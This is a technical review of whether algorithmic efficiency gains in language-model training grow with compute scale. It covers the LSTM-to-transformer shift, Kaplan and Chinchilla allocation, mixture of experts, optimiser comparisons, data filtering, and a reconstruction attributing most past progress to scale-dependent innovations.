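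The old translation results provide a rough check on the extrapolation beyond the range of the runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of AI, puts the extrapolated gain at about 91× for the compute of the original 2017 transformer. The current fits give about the same figure if the Retro Transformer uses 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The actual translation model that used this much compute showed a 23× gain over its competitor. The task and the competitor were different, so the fourfold discrepancy does not refute the extrapolation, but the evidence at that scale better supports a gain in the tens than one near 100.

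### Kaplan and Chinchilla allocation

Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing N as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would then make the model about five times as large and the dataset about twice as large. The Chinchilla paper recommended increasing both at about the same rate, so each would grow roughly threefold for the same increase in compute.

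Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token. They concluded that the best use of a budget was to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. They recognized that this could not continue indefinitely, because by their estimates avoiding overfitting required data to grow as C^0.54, and their recommendation supplied only about C^0.26. The two trends conflicted at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, where the predicted loss fell below what the available data would allow. They conjectured that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in text. The Chinchilla results suggest instead that the conflict arose because their allocation was wrong.

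Gundlach and colleagues cite two later investigations, by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song (both 2024), which traced the error to small models, uncounted vocabulary tables and a fixed warm-up. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary table out of their parameter count N because the trends looked cleaner without it. Under their published settings, a two-layer model of width 128 would have about 6.4 million parameters in the table and only 0.4 million elsewhere, while in a 48-layer model of width 1,600 the table would account for just 5% of the total. From the smaller model to the larger, the count without the table grows 3,750-fold, but the full count grows only about 230-fold. Leaving out the table therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

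The warm-up is the early phase of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues normally used a warm-up of 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. By the Chinchilla paper's rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens for its entire training. The long warm-up therefore made small models appear to need more data than they do, so the need for data seemed to rise slowly with model size.

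To calculate what the correction was worth, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla formula is true. They insert the values of N and D that Kaplan's rule gives for a budget C, calculate the resulting loss, and ask how much compute a run with the best allocation would need to reach it. With the Chinchilla constants, this gives

gain = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

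The first term in the brackets is the penalty for finite model size and the second is the penalty for finite data. C is the compute of the run that follows Kaplan's rule. Some values, with the model size and data that each rule prescribes for the same budget:

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan: parameters, tokens | Chinchilla: parameters, tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million, 960 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6× |
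| 10¹⁹ | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7× |
| 10²⁵ | 6.4 trillion, 260 billion | 120 billion, 14 trillion | 46× |

The gain from replacing Kaplan's rule with the Chinchilla allocation first falls and then rises as compute grows. At small budgets, Kaplan's rule makes the model too small and trains it on too much text. The two rules agree at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and the gain there is 1. It can't go lower, because the calculation assumes that the Chinchilla allocation is the best one. At larger budgets, Kaplan's rule makes the model too large and trains it on too little text. A developer who measured the gain only at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would conclude that it was disappearing, even though it grows again at larger budgets.

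At very large budgets, almost all the remaining reducible loss comes from the shortage of data. This part falls as C^(−0.0756), half as steeply as the loss under the best allocation, and the gain approaches a power law in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues suggest approximating the gain as 6.13 × 10⁻¹² · C^0.508 from roughly 10²³ FLOP, but this gives 3.0× at that budget and 31× at 10²⁵ FLOP, while the full formula gives 7.3× and 46×.

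How much of this gain developers received depends on how closely they had followed Kaplan's rule. Chen and colleagues list the training compute of OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 13B as 2.31 × 10²² FLOP, which implies about 300 billion training tokens. Kaplan's rule would have prescribed 76 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens for this budget, and the formula gives a gain of 4.4× from correcting that allocation. With the same constants, the gain from correcting the allocation OpenAI used is only about 1.1×. The largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters, so the 13B model isn't the best test of what developers did with their largest budgets. Still, it suggests that a calculation can overstate the historical gain if it assumes developers followed the rule exactly.

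The Kaplan rule is also an unusual baseline because it was itself a recent innovation. Its inventors estimated that it used 65% less compute than the common practice of training a smaller model until its loss had nearly levelled off. For a run that used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP under the Kaplan rule, the equivalent under the older practice would have used about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, with roughly 19 billion parameters and 330 billion tokens. But by the Chinchilla constants, the older practice was within about 20% of the best possible efficiency for this run. At large scale, some of the gain from Kaplan to Chinchilla therefore comes from reversing a loss of efficiency that the Kaplan rule introduced.

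### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. The model can therefore hold many more parameters without using many more operations per token. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting gain depends on scale, and published estimates of the gain range from below 2× to 20×.

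The Chinchilla formula helps explain why. Suppose the experts make a model with N active parameters behave like a dense model with mN parameters, at no extra compute. It then has the same loss as a dense model trained with m times the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is exactly m. If the number of experts is fixed and m stays the same as the model grows, the improvement is scale-invariant. But "mixture of experts" can also mean using more experts or dividing them up better as budgets grow, in which case m can rise, and the gain rises with it.

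Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of at most 2× applies to a constant number of experts. They based it on published comparisons, giving most weight to studies that compared mixture-of-experts and dense models, each at its best size for a given amount of compute. In one of these, by He (2024), the best mixture-of-experts model had a perplexity of 22 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better), while a dense model with twice the compute reached about 18. The gain from using mixture-of-experts was therefore well below 2×. Another study found a gain of 3×, but Gundlach and colleagues discounted it because it had not optimised the model sizes.

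Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7×, based on the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model that Google researchers introduced in 2021. A Switch model matched the performance of a dense model that used the same compute per token about seven times faster. The dense model in such a comparison has a fixed size, so it can use more compute only by training for longer, whereas a sensible developer would make it larger. By the Chinchilla constants, a dense model with 200 million parameters cannot get its reducible loss below 0.61, however long it trains. The measured gain would rise without limit as the target loss approached that plateau. A comparison with a dense model of fixed size can therefore give a larger gain than one with a dense model of the best size.

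Other figures reflect even more differences between the models being compared. Sanderson and colleagues calculate a gain of about 11× for DeepSeek's V3 over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because V3 used 2.8 million hours of chip time and Llama used 30.8 million. They acknowledge that the chips differed and that DeepSeek had made other algorithmic improvements. An earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters performed about as well as Meta's dense LLaMA2 7B with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5×.

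The largest estimates come from scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought reports a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP from *Towards Greater Leverage* and a 20× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP from a 2024 paper by Krajewski and colleagues, and says that both gains keep growing with compute. The two papers disagree about the size of the gain, since a single rising curve couldn't have the larger gain at the smaller compute budget.

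Part of the disagreement with the 2× figure probably comes from how each study configured the experts. Krajewski and colleagues predicted further gains from optimising granularity, or how finely a model divides its expert parameters into separate networks. A developer who optimises granularity at every compute budget follows a different recipe from one who only scales up an early design. In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but treat them as outside the historical period they study. The 2× figure is therefore an estimate for older recipes, and is weak evidence of how much mixture of experts helps a frontier developer in 2026.

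Sanderson and colleagues also class mixture of experts as dependent on compute, though they give no measured curve of its gains against scale. They argue that routing adds overhead, that small experts have too little capacity to specialise, and that the largest benefits appear above 10²³ FLOP. They add that a model with many experts needs enough memory and communication between chips to keep all its parameters available, even those idle for a given token. Gains measured in FLOP leave out these requirements, which are hardest to meet for developers with little hardware.

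### Model growth, looping and sparse attention

The other improvements whose gains have been measured to grow with scale are newer and much smaller. Chen and colleagues trained transformers made of an opening group of layers, a core group and a closing group. In their best variant, each token passes through two copies of the core for the first 50–80% of training. They then duplicate the trained core layers to make four copies and continue training the deeper model.

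The idea is that networks learn simple patterns first and need their full depth only later, so running all the layers from the start wastes compute. Chen and colleagues suggest that the waste increases with scale because the best models for larger budgets are deeper, and a larger share of their layers is useless early in training. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why the gain from growth, relative to the same design without it, rose from 1.09× at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.16× at 10²⁰.

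Chen and colleagues combined growth with a change to the connections between groups of layers. In a typical deep transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal, which gets larger from layer to layer. Later layers therefore contribute a shrinking share and may do almost nothing. The change rescales the signal between groups and adds back the output of the first group. It needs no extra parameters. Used without growth, it achieved a gain over a standard transformer of 1.12× at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.25× at 10²⁰.

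A looped version saves parameters because it stores only one copy of the core. When the number of loops increased during training, the gain was 1.36× at 10²⁰ FLOP, versus 1.55× with separate copies. The ratio between the two hardly changed with compute, so sharing parameters reduces the gain by a roughly constant factor. With fresh training data and a fixed number of loops, sharing did not improve the scaling exponent. The looped version becomes more efficient with scale because the number of loops grows during training.

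Chen and colleagues tested their extrapolation on a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. They calculate a gain of 1.8× at this budget of 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP and project 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOP. The test supports the new design's curve, but the standard transformer's loss at the same budget is extrapolated, so the 1.8× is only partly tested. Even if the projection is right, the gain grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. In the fits of Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM-to-transformer gain grows by 90% for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

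The same model also matched an estimated benchmark score for GPT-3 13B with about 20 times less compute. Chen and colleagues call this comparison only indicative because the training data and evaluation methods differed. The like-for-like gain in loss is 1.8×, so model growth can't account for the whole factor of 20. Still, the new design looks better on benchmark scores than on loss. According to the fitted curves, a standard transformer would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the new design to match the scores of successively larger GPT-3 models.

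Sparse attention may also belong here, although its gain depends more on text length than on training compute. Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the length. The 2019 version of sparse attention compares each token with a subset that grows only with the square root of the length. This subset is on the order of 100 tokens for a text of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 for a text of a million, so the relative saving in attention increases tenfold. Sanderson and colleagues estimate the overall gain at 4.8× to 7×, based mostly on running times rather than operation counts. They class it as dependent on compute because training on very long texts takes a lot of compute. A large model that processes only short texts would gain much less.

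They also trained small transformers at two sizes with several innovations they had classed this way. The innovations made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. This is consistent with a gain that rises with scale, but the gain had not risen above 1, and two sizes are too few to show how quickly it would increase.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

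The gains described so far are all in pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent improvement in reasoning and coding comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning as it attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Forethought thinks this technique probably produced the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, and expects its gains to depend strongly on scale.

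One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning can reinforce a success only after one has occurred. A model that solves one problem in ten needs ten attempts, on average, for each success, while a model that solves one in 100,000 needs 100,000. If larger pretrained models succeed more often, the same amount of reinforcement learning gives them far more successes to learn from. Forethought also points to several studies in which small models' performance levelled off well below that of larger ones. The compute-equivalent gain would be undefined for performance above a small model's plateau.

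Some of this dependence may come from the choice of problems, though. Easier problems would give a small model more successes, so a test with one fixed set could make the method look useless at a scale where it would have worked with a better set. The choice of problems explains the plateaus less easily, but they too could depend on how long the small models had trained beforehand. Forethought compares the small models with ones that were both larger and trained for longer, so the effect of size is uncertain.

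According to Forethought, no published work gives the gain as a function of compute for the reinforcement learning stage. A developer can spend extra compute on pretraining or on reinforcement learning, so a comparison at a given reference budget must also specify the split. The outcome is also hard to measure, because much of the value of reinforcement learning probably lies in how well the new skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and Forethought knows of no clear public method for measuring that. Forethought would be surprised to find no scale dependence at all, but describes the evidence as only suggestive.

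## Improvements whose gains stay constant or shrink with scale

Most refinements to the transformer since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Some evidence suggests that the savings from better optimisers and stricter filtering of training data shrink as runs grow, although researchers dispute this for optimisers.

### Testing components one at a time

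Gundlach and colleagues measured the smaller refinements by ablation. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older or competing version, and trained each variant on 20 tokens per parameter at several learning rates. By the 6ND rule, such a run takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. They compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. A model with that loss is still very poor, with uncertainty about the next token equivalent to a choice among 200 equally likely ones.

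They tested five kinds of component:

- The activation function is the simple nonlinear step inside each layer.
- Positional encoding tells the model the order of the tokens. The sinusoidal method adds a fixed wave pattern to each token's numbers, and the rotary method rotates them by an angle that depends on position.
- Normalisation rescales the numbers in each layer so that they do not grow or shrink out of control. It can come before or after the layer's main computation. LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the average, which RMSNorm leaves out.
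- The learning-rate schedule sets how the size of the training steps changes during a run.
- The optimiser turns the measured error into changes to the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all of them, while Adam and its variant AdamW adapt it to each parameter.

The current version of the paper gives these gains:

| Change | Gain at a loss of 5.3 |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm after the layer → RMSNorm before it | 1.87× |
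| SGD → AdamW | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal → rotary positional encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU → SwiGLU activation function | 1.17× |
| LayerNorm → RMSNorm, both before the layer | 1.09× |
| Worst → best of three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |
| Adam → AdamW | about 1× |

Some of these figures depend on the set-up. Sanderson and colleagues estimated the gain from rotary encoding at 1.7×, while Biderman and colleagues had earlier estimated 1.1× to 1.3×. Gundlach and colleagues expect this gain to vary with the length of the text, and their sequences had only 128 tokens. The SGD result comes from batches of 64 sequences, and Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD training with batches above 128. They also cite a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues, which found very little difference between SGD and Adam with the right settings.

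Counting FLOP also leaves out some of the benefit of these improvements. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and better schedules make training more stable, which matters to a developer who cannot risk a large run failing.

### Why the gains do not multiply

If the refinements were independent, their combined gain would be the product of their individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with the Retro Transformer, which reverts the activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and schedule all at once. From the Retro to the modern transformer, the product is 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The second comparison adds little independent evidence, because the product is about 2.7 times too high in both cases and the same four components seem to account for the excess.

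A possible explanation is that modern components work well only together. Suppose two components each give a gain of 1.1× alone but 2× as a pair. Removing either one from the complete model then reduces the gain by a factor of 1.8, and multiplying the two ablation results gives 3.3×, more than the pair's actual 2×. Components that do the same job would produce the opposite error. If either one alone gave the full 2×, removing just one would have no effect, and the ablations would miss the gain. Gundlach and colleagues favour the first explanation, and compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T.

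The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on how the gains are estimated. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across many model sizes. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues give 2.7× and 5.9× for the same two comparisons when they use individual training curves instead. The component results also seem to come from individual runs, so 2.7× is probably the fairer comparison with 3.55×. Multiplying the component gains would then overstate the combined gain by about 30%, compared with a factor of 2.7 when the combined gain is taken as 1.33×.

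### Less than 100× at small scale

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the field's total gain at small scale as 75.8×. They multiplied the measured 7.9× by three figures from the literature: 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenisers.

The dataset figure is the weakest part of this total because it rests on a 2024 comparison by Li and colleagues, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. That comparison used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, far more than the ablations, and Li and colleagues claimed a 10× gain for their own new dataset. With 10× instead of 3×, the total would be about 250×. Multiplying the four factors also assumes they are independent, which is unsafe given the ablation results. The limit of 100× is therefore uncertain, but even 250× is almost 90 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from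 historical models.

### How constant the constant gains are

Gundlach and colleagues call the post-2017 refinements scale-invariant because the Retro and modern transformers have nearly the same scaling exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. Under the formula for two power laws, the gain between these two fits grows as the modern transformer's compute to the power 0.045, or by about 11% for every tenfold increase in that compute.

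That growth is hard to see in a small experiment, but it adds up over a long extrapolation. The published fits cross at 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the gain is 1 by definition, and give a gain of 2.0× at 10²² FLOP. If the gain instead starts from the reported 1.33× at a loss of 5.3, it would reach about 2.7× at 10²² FLOP. Because the exponents are rounded, the true gap between them could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.005, so the gain could grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 over this range.

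Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless hold the gain from the refinements constant when they add up the gains for large runs. They count 2.6× for all the scale-invariant changes together. Mixture of experts accounts for a factor of 2, which leaves only 1.3× for the rest. That is between half and two thirds of the gain they themselves fit for the refinements at 10²² FLOP.

Chen and colleagues present the model-growth technique as improving with scale, but its gain grows at almost the same rate, about 10% per tenfold increase in scale. Whether such a gain counts as constant or growing depends mostly on how far one extrapolates, because the difference is negligible over one or two orders of magnitude but reaches a factor of nearly three over ten.

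The scaling experiment tested the four reverted components only as a group. Gundlach and colleagues infer that no single component changes the exponent much, but a gain that grows with scale in one could offset a gain that shrinks in another. They did test the optimiser by itself across model sizes, and SGD gave nearly the same slope as AdamW. The SGD runs were less stable, though, and the training curve bent slightly near the start.

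### Optimisers: a shrinking gain or poor tuning?

AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models. Newer optimisers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and use matrix multiplication to compute each update, instead of adjusting every parameter separately. Their developers have mostly reported speedups of 1.4× to 2× over AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, checked these claims with eleven optimisers and four model sizes from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the data that the Chinchilla rule recommends. For each model size, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data, and defined the speedup as how many times as much data AdamW would need to match the new optimiser's loss.

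They spent most of their effort on tuning. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They then retuned only the settings whose best value changed with scale and fitted a formula to predict the best values for the largest model.

With that much tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4× faster than AdamW at 130 million parameters. The best speedups fell to about 1.3× at the two middle sizes and 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, Muon no longer beat AdamW's average score across ten benchmarks (66.98 against 67.15). Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the standard amount of data.

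In their results, however, the speedup from the matrix-based optimisers fell with larger models but rose when a model of fixed size was trained on more data, so it did not follow a single trend with compute. Muon was best with the standard amount of data, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, overtook it at eight times that amount. A developer who trains a fairly small model on a lot of text so that it is cheap to run might therefore gain more from these optimisers than the headline trend suggests.

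Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that the decline comes from poor settings rather than scale itself. Tuning a large model thoroughly takes too much compute, so developers rely on hyperparameter transfer. They find the best settings for small models and a rule for how those settings change with size, then extrapolate to larger models (*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, 2026). If the rule suits AdamW better than Muon, Muon's performance relative to AdamW declines as models grow.

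Qiu and colleagues tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a model with 190 million parameters, then used the μP rule to set learning rates for models of up to 1.4 billion. The rule chooses each layer's learning rate so that a training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount, whatever the layer's width. They also reduced weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters towards zero, in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed around 1.4× faster than AdamW at every size. When the small model's settings were left unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. Under another scaling rule, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup was less than 1.1× at 1.4 billion parameters.

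These differences in compute correspond to tiny differences in loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that the scaling exponent can be as low as 0.05 when researchers do not subtract the irreducible loss, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. At that exponent, the gap between 1.1× and 1.4× is about 1.2% of the loss, which a moderately bad learning rate could easily cause.

Other work partly supports this suspicion. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that the best learning rate shifts more with model size for Muon than for Adam, and that in one setting the scaling law with transferred settings diverged noticeably from the one with the best settings. In another setting, which used a GPT-2 model, the best learning rate also shifted, but the loss was so insensitive to it that the transferred value was nearly as good. *Spectral Condition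 for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that for Muon and Shampoo, the best learning rate shifts with size under the standard set-up but stays roughly stable under a corrected one.

None of this proves that badly transferred settings explain the decline that Wen and colleagues found. They adjusted the settings as models grew, using a formula fitted separately for each optimiser. They checked the formula's predictions with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and its settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. But they describe this check only for AdamW. If the formula was slightly worse for Muon, Muon's measured speedup would be too low at the size where the decline is largest.

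Qiu and colleagues' constant gain also has limited support, because at 20 tokens per parameter their largest model used only about 54 times the compute of their smallest. Developers have since used Muon to train models with around a trillion parameters, which makes it less likely that Muon becomes worse than AdamW at 7 billion. These runs had no matching AdamW runs for comparison, so they can't show whether the gain is 1.1× or 1.4×. A roughly constant gain seems somewhat more likely than a steadily shrinking one, but a careful search for Muon's best settings at a few billion parameters would be much better evidence than either extrapolation.

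### Data filtering and the cost of repetition

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam, menus and broken text. Filtering raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. The smaller amount is not a problem if the filtered text lasts for the whole training run. If it runs out, the developer has to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition.

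Large models face a shortage of heavily filtered text. The DCLM-Baseline dataset keeps about 1% of the original text, or 3.8 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, which would take more than five passes through the dataset. Earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes.

The best data filter depends on the compute budget. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, credit Goyal and colleagues (2024) with showing that looser filters were better at larger budgets for models that combine images and text. They also cite Fang and colleagues (2025), who found that at low compute, repeating high-quality text could beat a single pass over a larger amount of loosely filtered text.

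Mohri and colleagues asked whether, with enough compute, it is best to train on unfiltered data. They drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50% of the tokens, and the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text.

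After 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes, models with 15 million parameters were still worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on four of the five filtered versions. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually became better than those trained on any of the five. Judged by the best model at each compute level, the unfiltered pool went from the worst choice at small budgets to the best at large ones. The compute-equivalent gain from filtering therefore starts above 1 and falls below it. At the lowest losses reached by models trained on the unfiltered pool, the gain is undefined because no amount of extra compute was enough for models trained on the filtered versions to match them.

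Mohri and colleagues attribute this to model capacity. A small model that has to fit spam has less room for everything else, while a large one can fit the spam with parameters that barely affect the rest. To test this, they added junk to the pool. Documents with their words in random order made the smallest model worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without them. The exception was the most extreme mixture, where the loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to appear together. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be more harmful than noise, since a model can't separate them from true ones by their style.

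It would be misleading to call this simply a gain that shrinks with compute, because the amount of available text matters just as much. For a model with a billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues measured how long training had to continue before the unfiltered pool beat RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the text. The last column follows from the 6ND rule:

| Size of unfiltered pool (tokens) | Passes through the pool | Training compute (FLOP) |
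|---|---|---|
| 670 million | about 1 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion | about 3 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion | about 10 | 6 × 10²⁰ |

Making the pool 15 times larger raised the compute needed to reach the crossing point by a factor of about 150. Larger models reach it after fewer passes, so a developer with a large pool would also need a large model. From these trends, Mohri and colleagues project that an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They compare this with an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest pretraining runs, 2,000 times less, and agree that filtering remains important when compute is the bottleneck.

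They made the projection in two ways, one with 600 tokens per parameter and the other with four passes through the data, and took the agreement between the results as a sign of robustness. But the two versions imply very different training runs. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for some 40 passes, and the second a model with about 170 trillion parameters trained for four. Both are also extrapolations to the whole web from data pools at most 1/24,000 its size. The experiments are good evidence that the crossing exists, but weak evidence of where it lies for the whole web.

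In runs with plenty of data, by contrast, filtering improved results, as one would expect. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens from three large web datasets. Filtered text gave significantly better results on eight common tasks than a random sample of the same size. The filter did not reduce the amount of training text, so its only effect was to improve quality.

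### Built-in assumptions about images

The title of Mohri and colleagues' paper refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods built on human knowledge tend to lose to general methods that can use more compute. Image recognition is a well-known example. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet check every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and treats them much like the tokens of a text, so it has to learn most of this from examples.

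Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer in 2020. Trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images, it caught up and then overtook them. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images that helped on the smaller dataset, but the transformer could learn the equivalent from a larger one.

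Touvron and colleagues soon trained competitive vision transformers on ImageNet alone with a better training recipe, so part of the original gap came from tuning. In 2023, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched vision transformers that had used similar amounts of compute. The advantage of convolutional networks' built-in assumptions shrank with more data, but it is less clear that those assumptions became a handicap.

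### How small-scale tests mislead

Small tests can make a useless idea look good if the baseline is weak. Wen and colleagues took the GPT-3 training recipe, which many optimiser papers had used as their baseline, and changed only the learning rate. For a 100-million-parameter model, this made AdamW twice as fast, a gain as large as many of those papers had claimed for a new optimiser.

Using the same settings for two optimisers does not make a comparison fair, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Poor settings can also hide a real improvement. At 520 million parameters, SOAP lost its advantage over Mars, a competing optimiser, when SOAP's learning rate was twice its best value.

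Comparing runs before they finish causes another error. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which brings the loss down quickly. Wen and colleagues saw optimisers change rank several times during this phase, and they recommend comparing only finished runs. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues may have this problem, because the better variants probably passed the common threshold of 5.3 partway through their runs, before they had the full benefit of the falling learning rate. In that case, the true gains are somewhat larger than measured.

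Even a perfectly tuned test gives little evidence about scales outside its range. Testing data filters only on a model with 15 million parameters would not reveal that the unfiltered pool works better at larger scale. Small-scale tests can also lead researchers to discard ideas that become useful only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms could make small models worse and large ones better, which would make them hard to discover, as well as to use, without enough compute.

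Developers with enough compute test directly whether gains persist at larger scale. In a 2025 video, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed the training of GPT-4.5 with several people who worked on it. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) lists them as Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam. A write-up by Timewell reports, without identifying the speaker, that promising results from small experiments often disappeared or reversed at large scale. OpenAI therefore began large trial runs about a year before the real one. It started from GPT-4's design, which it knew to be stable, and added new elements one by one to check that each still helped as the scale grew. This procedure can catch gains that fade, but OpenAI would still miss a change that helps only in combination with another if it rejected the first before trying the second.

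## The claim that most past progress came from scale-dependent innovations

Gundlach and colleagues argue that two scale-dependent changes could account for most of the training efficiency that language models gained up to 2023. These are the move from LSTMs to transformers and the correction of Kaplan's allocation rule. They start from measurements on small models, extrapolate them to the size of real ones, and multiply the resulting gains. The main rival explanation is better training data, which their experiments held fixed.

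### How the reconstruction works

The researchers measure power laws only for small LSTMs and transformers, and these give a gain of 7.9× at a loss of 5.3. They extrapolate the fitted lines to larger budgets and read off the gain at each one. To assign dates to the budgets, they use the compute frontier, a trend in which the training compute of notable models grows 4.1× a year and reaches 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. A line through only the top model at each date would be steeper.

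With this method, the measured gain from the same invention grows every year. By the published fits, replacing an LSTM with the Retro Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 90 at 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the trend's value for 2017, and by a factor of about 1,400 at the trend's value for 2023. The architecture is the same in both years, so this 16-fold increase comes entirely from the larger training compute.

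The researchers' own figure for this change in 2023 is 1,309×. They credit 352× to the move from the LSTM to the Kaplan Transformer and 3.7× to the later correction of Kaplan's allocation rule. The Kaplan Transformer is their Retro Transformer with a calculated penalty for following Kaplan's rule, not a model they trained separately. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, that penalty is a factor of 3.7. They then multiply by 2.6 for mixture of experts and the smaller refinements, whose gains they hold constant at every scale.

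| Change | Gain by 2023 | Doublings | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM → Kaplan Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan → Chinchilla allocation | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The 3.7× is one factor of the 1,309×, so its size does not affect the total. How closely developers followed Kaplan's rule is unclear, but this affects only the split between the first two rows. If the real correction was 1.1×, as the Chinchilla constants imply for GPT-3 13B, the transformer's part would rise to about 1,200×, and the two changes together would still make up 88% of the log gain.

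The total efficiency gain of 3,360× equals 11.7 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes supply 10.3 of those doublings, or 88% of the log gain. Logarithms are needed because the gains multiply, and multiplied factors don't naturally divide into parts that add up to the whole.

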